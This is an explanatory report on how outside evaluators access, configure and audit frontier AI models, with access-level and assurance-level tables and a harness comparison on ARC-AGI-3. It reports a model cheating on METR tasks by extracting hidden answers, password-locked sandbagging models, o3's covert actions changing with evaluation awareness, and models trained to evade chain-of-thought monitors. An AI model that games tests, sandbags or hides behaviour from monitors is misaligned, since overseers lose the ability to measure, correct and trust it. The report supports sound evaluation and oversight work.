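# Who may run or modify an AI system during evaluation, and how independence is protected

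## What an AI evaluation involves and who takes part

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system. Someone gives the system a set of tasks, records what it does and judges the results. A safety evaluation tests whether the system could cause serious harm, for example by helping a beginner make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or acting against the wishes of the people who operate it. The company that builds the system, the developer, uses the results when deciding whether to release a new model and with what protections. Developers do much of the testing internally, as Business Standard noted in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* in November 2026. An evaluator is anyone who tests the system or examines the evidence about it, and an outside evaluator is one that is not part of the developer.

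Outside testing of the most capable models goes back to GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) dates OpenAI's own use of outside testing to that model. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluations by METR, a nonprofit research group that measures how much AI systems can do on their own, starting in March 2023 with GPT-4 and Claude, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links AISI with counterparts in nine other jurisdictions, dates from November 2024, according to the network's *Best Practice* (2026). In autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic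 promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and in November OpenAI announced the first four organisations, as Boise State Public Radio reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Running, configuring and modifying

Running a system means sending it inputs and collecting its outputs. Configuring it means choosing the conditions under which it runs, such as how long it may reason, which tools it may use or which filters are active, without changing the model itself. Modifying it means changing the model, normally through further training, which alters its weights (the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds). Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and each checkpoint they hand over is a different model.

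Removing a safeguard can mean configuring the system or modifying the model, depending on the safeguard. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and trained refusals that a developer adds to prevent harmful use or behaviour. An engineer can turn off a filter without changing the model. A trained refusal is part of the model's weights, so removing it takes more training, although a clever prompt may get round it. OpenAI uses such training to make what it calls "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, however harmful. "The model without safeguards" can therefore mean a model with its filters turned off or one retrained not to refuse, and readers of a result need to know which one the evaluator used.

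### From the question to the published report

An AI evaluation is easiest to follow through a single case. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and published its account in June. Tests by AISI can fill in the steps that METR describes in little detail.

The evaluator first chooses a question. METR was concerned about catastrophic loss of control, and in particular whether the model could fully automate AI research. It focused more on the model's abilities than on its inclinations, because it considers ability the more important limit on that risk for current models. The choice of question limits what the evaluation can find, even before anyone runs or modifies the system. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute reports that performance varies greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is not enough to judge how much help a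 model could give in another. Whoever chooses the area can therefore, deliberately or not, choose one that gives a reassuring result.

Next, someone writes the tasks and defines success. METR used its existing suite of software tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI's latest published test used something more elaborate, a simulated company network named Zero Energy. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The model had to take over the research part of the network by recovering a scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI's staff try to write, review and approve the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before a model arrives, partly because an approaching release leaves little time for checking. Early approval also makes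 it harder to redefine success after seeing the results. Task authors worry that a developer could record the questions as they pass through its servers. If those questions later end up in training data, a future model may score well from memory, so AISI asks developers to guarantee that they will not log them.

The developer then supplies a checkpoint. OpenAI gave METR the final one and a second version labelled "railfree", a name that suggests reduced safeguards. METR reached both through an API, an interface that passes requests to a model on computers the developer controls. An evaluator with this kind of access can run the system only by sending it requests. It cannot see the weights, and it largely trusts the developer about which model is answering. The evaluator may also receive an early version. OpenAI told a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside evaluators of its o3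 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch. Errors can also occur without bad intent. The International Network warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, for instance by storing its weights at lower precision, and advises evaluators to compare trial results with the developer's published scores or with other evaluations. This should catch accidents, but it would be much less effective if the developer had misreported its own scores.

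The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and limits. METR used its own, a fairly simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and OpenAI provided a guide to setting up Codex, its coding-agent software. Whoever builds the harness can change a score substantially without changing the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier material so that the model kept what it needed. It also cites an AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off at the highest budget.

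Elicitation is work done to bring out the most a model can do, such as improving prompts and tools and sometimes giving the model extra training. A developer that hopes for a low score on dangerous abilities has a reason to do too little of it, though OpenAI's stated policy is to ask outside evaluators to include at least a baseline run in Codex so that they do not underrate its models. Elicitation can also inflate a model's score if the evaluator tunes prompts on the same questions used for the final score. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result, and not looking at the second group until tuning is over.

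Usually only the developer can switch off the safeguards. Testing without them shows what the underlying model can do, but not how well the released product would resist misuse. If they stay on, the model may refuse a request even though a determined attacker could still get it to comply. AISI therefore wants access to both versions, as well as the ability to turn safeguards on and off and to train the model further. Developers decide whether to grant such requests, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced a review of how it assesses them, following incidents in outside cyber tests. A developer can also change the safeguards after the evaluator has finished. Before GPT-5.5 was released, AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats safeguards across many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state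 of government evals* (2026) recounts that AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim about the released version.

The evaluator now runs the tasks, often many times. It decides how many attempts to allow and when to stop, and it can make mistakes in the set-up. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the model succeeded in every run it completed. But a misconfigured router let it reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones, which gave it a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI disclosed the fault and said that the network had no human defenders. During the runs, an evaluator may read the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning text it produces before it answers. OpenAI explains in its test report on GPT-5.6 that its models can produce this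 text at length. Developers often hide the raw text from ordinary users, but OpenAI gave METR access to it.

Scoring mattered more than anything else in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model should complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. For instance, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer when the task was to work the answer out. METR had three options for handling those attempts and published all three.

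| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The model, tasks and recorded runs are identical in every row, yet the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest. METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on the long-run trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. To its credit, METR is open about relying partly on the developer's own numbers, but that reliance makes its conclusion less independent than its testing.

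METR wrote the report itself, under a non-disclosure agreement that required approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR says the review did not change the report's conclusions or tone. At this stage, changing the system can no longer affect the result, but people can still influence what readers learn about it.

### The kinds of evaluator

The developer's own staff can do all of this without asking permission. They choose the checkpoint, have access to the weights, and can repeat a test throughout training.

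A contractor brings expertise that the developer lacks. For example, Anthropic says in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) that it hired the firm Gryphon Scientific to build tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls such work "supplementation" in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) and says its purpose is more to add specialists or capacity than to check a safety claim.

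An unconnected body chooses its own methods and does not work for the developer. METR comes close to this, as it takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts access and tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. METR lists 15 model evaluations and marks 12 as partnerships with a developer and three as having no company involvement. Those three all concern DeepSeek and Qwen models, Chinese systems that anyone could download. Contractors and unconnected bodies are hard to tell apart in practice, because OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside evaluators and only some decline.

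Government institutes can draw on secret information about threats, which private evaluators mostly cannot. These institutes are not necessarily regulators. The AI Security Institute, for example, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

All of these bodies may evaluate a model, but some also audit a company, meaning that they check its safety practices and claims. METR did this in 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of its models automating research. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. An audit can expose bad reasoning that no test of a model would reveal. But documents describe how a safeguard should work, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes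 that they give limited insight into how it performs under stress. Model tests can also miss problems. METR worries that training might teach future models to evade a company's monitoring, and it says that an ordinary test before release cannot settle the matter because the answer depends on the company's internal systems.

### Independence, competence and access

The main difficulty is that the developer owns the system and knows it best, but also has the most to gain from a favourable result, since a bad one can delay an expensive product. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that testing under its own safety policy was insufficient because it depended on decisions by individual private companies. Giving all the testing to outsiders does not remove the difficulty. AISI says that good testing requires regular technical discussions with the developer's staff, including their advice on how to elicit the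 model's abilities and the results of their internal tests. Outsiders may miss what the model can do without that help, but accepting it gives the developer a way to influence the findings.

People who call an evaluator "trusted" often conflate independence, competence and access. Independence is the freedom to choose methods, reach conclusions and report them without pressure from the developer. Competence is the skill to run a sound test. Access is permission to use the systems and information that the test requires. A developer's own safety team may have plenty of competence and access but very little independence. A university researcher with an ordinary chatbot subscription may be independent and highly skilled but have no way to examine an unreleased model.

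AISI's access to models can depend on factors unrelated to its skill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute highly effective but notes that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to give AISI new models before release. It had reversed that request by October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

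AISI's American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to no developer, but it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Some critics fear that officials could soften the center's findings out of deference to the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more prominence, and perhaps more money.

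## How much access an evaluator gets

An evaluator needs permission to use the model, information about how the developer built, tested and protected it, and enough time to do the work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate parts of access because more of one does not fully make up for a lack of another. For example, questioning a model will probably not reveal a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour), even if the evaluator has all the training data. Similarly, extra documents are of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them.

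### From a public account to the weights

An evaluator with no special arrangement has the same access as any customer: it can send prompts to the public API and read the answers. This is enough to find out whether the released product gives harmful help. But the filters stay on, and limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for reliable statistics. Testing also can't start until the model is public.

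An evaluator with access before release can report a dangerous ability while the developer can still delay the launch. If the developer also lets the evaluator turn off the filters or use a helpful-only version of the system, the evaluator can run the same tasks with and without safeguards and estimate how much protection they provide.

The raw chain of thought helps to explain why a model failed a task. If a model does not complete a hacking task, its reasoning may show that it tried several approaches and got stuck, or that it identified a way in but declined to use it. The final answer might look the same in both cases. Charnock and colleagues still class access to the chain of thought as black-box access, along with access to helpful-only models and filters that the evaluator can switch off, because the evaluator sees only text that the model produces.

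Grey-box access gives an evaluator a partial view of the model's internals or a limited ability to change it. For example, the evaluator may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. These are useful for studying rare behaviour. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 1% chance of giving it in 100 runs, but with log-probabilities an evaluator can estimate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to appear.

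Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that the evaluator chooses, also counts as grey-box access. It helps evaluators find out whether safety training has removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. This matters especially if customers will be able to fine-tune the model, since some of them may undo the safety training.

An evaluator with access to a model's internal activity can read its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The evaluator can also build a probe, a small program that looks for patterns in those numbers associated with behaviour such as deception. An evaluator who can change the activations as well can suppress such a pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This technique, called steering, can help show whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

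Full white-box access adds gradients, which show what small changes to the input or weights would most affect the output. An evaluator can use them to search for weaknesses instead of guessing. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model towards any goal by writing its own loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. These methods give the best available estimate of what a capable attacker could do with a stolen copy.

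An evaluator can use training data to explain results that testing the model alone would not explain. They may want to check how much material on dangerous biology got past the developer's filters, or whether the data included descriptions of the tests they are running. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a digest of recent research, training on descriptions of evaluations made models score as safer, and training on descriptions of chain-of-thought monitors led them to evade those monitors. An evaluator without access to the data could mistake the safer scores for a real improvement in safety.

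Internal documents help an evaluator check the developer's claims. The system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and the list of tools show whether the tested set-up resembles the product. Records of internal tests vary in detail. OpenAI once gave METR a company attestation that METR's findings did not contradict its own, which was useful but left METR with little to examine. A description of OpenAI's methods would have allowed more scrutiny, and full transcripts could show whether a low score came from a weak model or from weak testing. In October 2026, METR said that outside evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI's November agreements offer less access than that. Tom's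 Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has promised employee-like access.

### Access Levels and the EU Code

Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define this in detail. It mentions three standards that a developer might meet: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an Access Level (AL) for each standard, with each level including everything in the one before it.

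| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chains of thought and filters that the evaluator can turn off | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, design and performance of filters | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, responses of the filters | Tool settings and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
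| AL3 | Activations, gradients, custom loss functions, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 when a new model is considerably more capable than the last. AL3 might suit an even larger jump in capability if the decision to release depends on the results.

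Charnock and colleagues' mapping is their own reading of the Code, and some parts of it are better supported than others. Black-box testing before release is a reasonable candidate for best practice because several large developers already allow it. The case for including helpful-only models and chains of thought in AL1 is less direct. The Code requires developers to provide the versions with the fewest safeguards, and their chains of thought, for outside monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should have them before release too, since the cost and security risk would be about the same. They place fine-tuning and log-probabilities at AL2 because OpenAI had offered both by 2023. They consider AL3 beyond the state of the art because, as far as they could tell in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

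Even AL1 includes more access than some evaluators have received. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. In that time they could use existing tests and basic prompting, but they had little chance to design new tests or repeat failed ones. "Best practice" therefore partly describes what developers are expected to do, not only what they already do. Charnock and colleagues also warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply with the Code.

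### What an auditor can conclude

An evaluator could have AL3 access to one model and still know almost nothing about the company's other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for mistaking a correct finding about one part of a company for a finding about the whole. For instance, an auditor might correctly conclude that a company controls its main product well but miss an internal tool with much broader permissions. Or a company might loosen a filter the week after the audit, so that the report no longer describes what people are using.

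Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can support. The examples below paraphrase the kind of conclusion an audit could support at each level.

| Level | Typical work | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months with an API, several model versions and company statements | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need expert elicitation, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
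| AAL-2 | Months of grey-box testing, staff interviews and checks of sampled records | The company's own tests can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years of monitoring, with white-box access to all models | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
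| AAL-4 | Continuous checks of hardware and records, with unannounced inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that the designers of the checks had never thought of |

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, an auditor can find mistakes, negligence and some cherry-picking, but assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks closest to AAL-1, because it used API access and relied partly on OpenAI's scores. Its findings may still be right, but an evaluation at that level is unlikely to settle whether OpenAI is hiding something.

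Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered neither feasible yet, but thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, research organisations that evaluate AI models and would probably gain work from wider auditing. This is a reason to be careful with the cost estimates, but it has little bearing on the reasoning behind the levels.

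The levels do not exactly match Charnock's. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores used to compute a model's token probabilities, in AAL-1, whereas Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box access. A developer that announces "black-box access" has therefore not said precisely what it will provide. Brundage and colleagues also propose that if a company withholds access without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as established standards in financial auditing allow.

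### How thin access produces wrong answers

A false negative occurs when an evaluator misses a dangerous ability that the model has. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an experiment on models that deliberately underperform, or sandbag. A red team built "password-locked" models, which show their full ability only when the prompt contains a password. Without it, the models imitated weaker ones, and a blue team that looked only at their outputs could not reliably pick them out. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the same kind of task, however, brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. An evaluator with only API access could have tested the same models and judged them harmless.

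The red team built these models to hide their abilities, so the result does not show that commercial models do the same. The researchers also caution that their methods might work differently on real sandbagging. The digest mentioned above describes a fine-tuning method that uses weak demonstrations followed by weak rewards. It recovers 86–99% of hidden ability, but whether it works depends on how the sandbagging model was trained.

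A false positive is the opposite mistake, where an evaluator sees a danger that is not there. The same experiment included harmless quirks as distractions, and several detection methods mistook them for sandbagging. An evaluator with limited access would find it hard to correct such an error. Charnock and colleagues point out that more time would let it repeat the test, and more information would help it interpret an odd result. An evaluator that receives the model only a few days before release has little time to do either.

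Deeper access did not completely solve the problem. A large improvement after fine-tuning may indicate that a model was sandbagging, but the researchers warn that this test could also produce false alarms. The blue team's white-box probes showed promise, but they were hard to interpret and calibrate, and the team did not fully trust them. An evaluator with access to activations still has to prove that its probe measures what it is supposed to.

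### The argument over white-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was an early argument for letting evaluators do more than query a model. An evaluator limited to queries can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and its assumptions influence which ones it tries. If it explains the model's behaviour from the outputs alone, it may get the cause wrong. Casper and colleagues therefore wanted auditors to have access to the model's internals and "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer designed and trained the model.

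*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) views black-box testing more favourably. The paper treats it as the minimum for an informative audit, without claiming that it is always enough. It notes that black-box testing works on any kind of model, is easy for an auditor to repeat, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. It also claims that the results will be faithful to how the system behaves in practice.

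This last claim is much less convincing now. Many recent models show evaluation awareness, meaning they can tell a test from real use and sometimes behave differently during the test. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) had compared black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope and said that it struggles with some of a model's more complex inclinations. Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse because the evaluator may be observing behaviour that occurs only in tests.

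Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), published in May with the auditing institute AVERI, bases its argument on this problem. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo studied covert actions, in which a model hides or distorts what it is doing. When the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from o3's chain of thought, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Adding such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test could therefore make the model look much safer than it is.

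Models do not always write down their suspicion that they are being evaluated, so an evaluator who reads only the chain of thought can miss it. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, in which probes of the model's activations put unspoken evaluation awareness at 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness expressed in its reasoning. Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns associated with this awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

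Apollo makes three recommendations based on this evidence. Evaluators should have access to at least raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, the relevant tools and intermediate activations. A developer that suppresses evaluation awareness in its own tests should let outside evaluators do the same. More generally, outside evaluators should have access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators do not need it or that an alternative works equally well.

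The evidence is strong for deeper access but weaker for complete access. The o3 experiment required permission to edit the chain of thought, which a normal API does not give, but it did not require a copy of the weights. The Mythos Preview figures depend on probes, and the sandbagging experiment showed that probes can be hard to trust. Apollo also specialises in evaluations for deception, so it has an interest in the outcome. Even so, its argument for equal access is hard to answer. Anthropic's own staff produced the Mythos Preview figures, and an outsider who cannot run the same analysis has to take Anthropic's word for them.

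The disagreement also affects how people read the EU Code. In January, Charnock and colleagues put full access to activations in the "more innovative" category. By May, Apollo wanted this access to count as the state of the art for evaluations of loss of control, which would make it much harder for a developer to refuse. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends more broadly that policymakers standardise meaningful outside access and ensure that humans can still read models' reasoning.

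### Why developers hold back

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about access. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without any of the developer's filters or monitoring. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and the full model, including the weights, leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A developer cannot take a model back once people have downloaded it.

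Partial access can also reveal secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Someone with a helpful-only version could use it to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked list of a filter's weaknesses would help anyone trying to get past it. These risks exist even when the evaluator is honest, because an attacker might steal the evaluator's password.

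Evaluators who work with several developers may carry useful knowledge from one company to the next, perhaps without meaning to. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that AI companies feared evaluators' staff would take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators, and barring evaluators placed inside one company from working inside another at the same time. Observation might protect secrets, but it would also make it harder to interview an employee who has something critical to say.

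Company staff also have to set up the access, answer questions and supervise sensitive work, often in the weeks before a release, when engineers are busiest. A longer evaluation can delay the launch. The developer may also keep changing the model during those 20 business days, in which case the evaluator will have studied a version that nobody will use.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators use selected tools through an API, accounts can expire automatically, and one employee can act as the contact for all requests. They consider AL2 clearly feasible today. For more sensitive work, Apollo Research has suggested secure rooms and software that lets evaluators analyse a model's internals without copying them, and *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes specialised hardware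 for a similar purpose. These measures are better at preventing theft than at protecting trade secrets, because some evaluators need to know the secrets themselves, such as how a developer filtered its training data.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, tries to make decisions about access more specific. It draws on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts. Evaluators, security specialists and staff from AI developers took part, and Google supported the project.

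The result is a table called the Access–Risk Matrix. Its eight rows are kinds of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure. Its columns are seven security risks, such as model theft, accidental exposure and accounts that stay active after an evaluation ends, plus "weaponisation", the use of the model to cause real harm. Most cells contain a rating. HIGH means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be significantly harder to cause without it. MED means the access makes the harm noticeably easier, and LOW means it contributes only indirectly.

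In their risk matrix, Hurel and colleagues rate "Model Theft" as HIGH for "Model Internals (Read)", the access an evaluator might request to look for signs of deception. The dangers they list are direct copying of the weights and theft of the architectural design. The rating makes sense for weights, because anyone who obtains the file has an exact copy of the model. A thief with only query access would have to collect many answers and train an imitation on them, a risk that Hurel and colleagues rate as MED.

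The developer then consults a separate table of protections against model theft. It could keep the weights in protected hardware or in an environment from which nobody can export files. The developer and evaluator could together screen the people involved, limit their access to the agreed task and review logs of what they did. A contract could require the evaluator to destroy any data it kept.

The cell is too broad to be the only basis for deciding the request. The same row covers a few activations read through an API and a complete copy of the weights, although only the copy gives a thief the whole model. A sensible developer might agree to share the activations but not the weights. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect them to change with the context. They also acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, and many of their real examples come from outside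 AI evaluations.

One adaptation of Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels (AL) makes some changes, including moving the raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2. An evaluator promised "AL1 access" would therefore need to ask which definition the developer is using.

The matrix also leaves out the benefits of access. For example, ordinary query access has a HIGH rating for jailbreaks because sending prompts is the main way to find them. But developers invite outside evaluators partly to find jailbreaks before criminals do.

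## Who sets up and alters the system under test

Once an evaluator has access to a model, someone has to decide how to set it up. The developer may want a different harness, the evaluator may want the filters turned off, and either may want to change something after seeing the first results. Whether a change helps or distorts a test depends mostly on what the evaluator is trying to show.

In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluations, OpenAI separates three kinds of claim and recommends a different set-up for each.

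| Claim | Recommended set-up | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task at its best | The strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | How the evaluator elicited the ability, how much effort it allowed, and why the set-up is realistic |
| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance | The shared conditions, the cost and any known limitations |
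| The safeguards can withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker in question | Which safeguards were on, the method of attack and its budget |

The right harness depends on the claim being tested. Tuning the harness to one model shows what that model can do, but makes it look better than a rival tested without such tuning. A plain, shared harness is fairer for comparisons but may fail to show abilities that users will later see. OpenAI advises evaluators to call a score a lower bound if it is still rising when the budget runs out. It also warns that a safeguard test with too large a budget can exaggerate the danger.

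Most of this is sensible, though OpenAI has a stake in which harness is used. It suggests its own Codex software as a fixed harness for comparing coding agents from different companies, and a rival could reasonably object that OpenAI's models may be better suited to it. The playbook also leaves open how to test a model's inclinations, such as whether it would deceive people.

### Necessary and distorting changes

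Tests often need safeguards switched off, extra tools, more computing time or fine-tuning. A special version of the model, training on the tasks or an undisclosed update usually distorts the result. A reasonable division of responsibility would look like this:

| Change | Who should make it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off safeguards | The developer, at the evaluator's request | Which filters were off, and whether the developer had also retrained the model not to refuse |
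| Adding tools or internet access | The evaluator, with the developer's agreement if the model could reach anything outside the test | Every tool and its permissions, and the result of a network check |
| Allowing more computing time | The evaluator, within a limit set before the first run | Tokens, attempts, cost, and whether the score was still rising |
| Fine-tuning to bring out an ability | The evaluator, with tools from the developer | The training examples and method, and scores before and after |
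| Using a special version | The developer, only if the evaluator agrees and the report names the version | How it differs from the product |
| Training on the tasks | Nobody | Any known overlap between the tasks and the training data |
| Updating the model midway | The developer, only after telling the evaluator | The time of the update, and which runs used which version |

If a test used a model with its safeguards off or with extra training, the report should not present the result as the behaviour of the released model.

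If a developer updates a model during an evaluation without telling the evaluator, the resulting score can fail to describe either version. Suppose a model completes 40% of tasks and the developer replaces it halfway through with a version that completes 80%. An evaluator who ran half the tasks on each would report about 60%. Technical checks can sometimes detect the replacement, but if the developer announces it, the evaluator can start again or report the two versions separately.

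The record should also be detailed enough for another team to repeat the evaluation from it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a test may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, and that these are often hard to get. Even the temperature setting, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, can affect the result.

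### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation publishes ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score compares its efficiency with that of human testers.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of this low score to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

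OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises older material instead of dropping it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, but anyone can play the public games, so outsiders can check at least part of it.

ARC Prize kept its own harness and added a second one. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it with both harnesses on unpublished games. The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

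| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

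The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide what to write in its notes, so the 62.7% measures how well Astra plays under the same conditions as other models. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's reasoning between requests and uses compaction, so the 99.9% measures how well Astra plays with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. By OpenAI's own playbook, the 99.9% is evidence of what the system can do at its best, and the 62.7% is suitable for comparing models.

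The two headline figures also differ in reasoning effort, because each is the best score for its harness. Changing the harness adds 35.9 percentage points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so small differences, such as the one between 98.4% and 99.9%, may not mean much.

People soon compared scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated alongside Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

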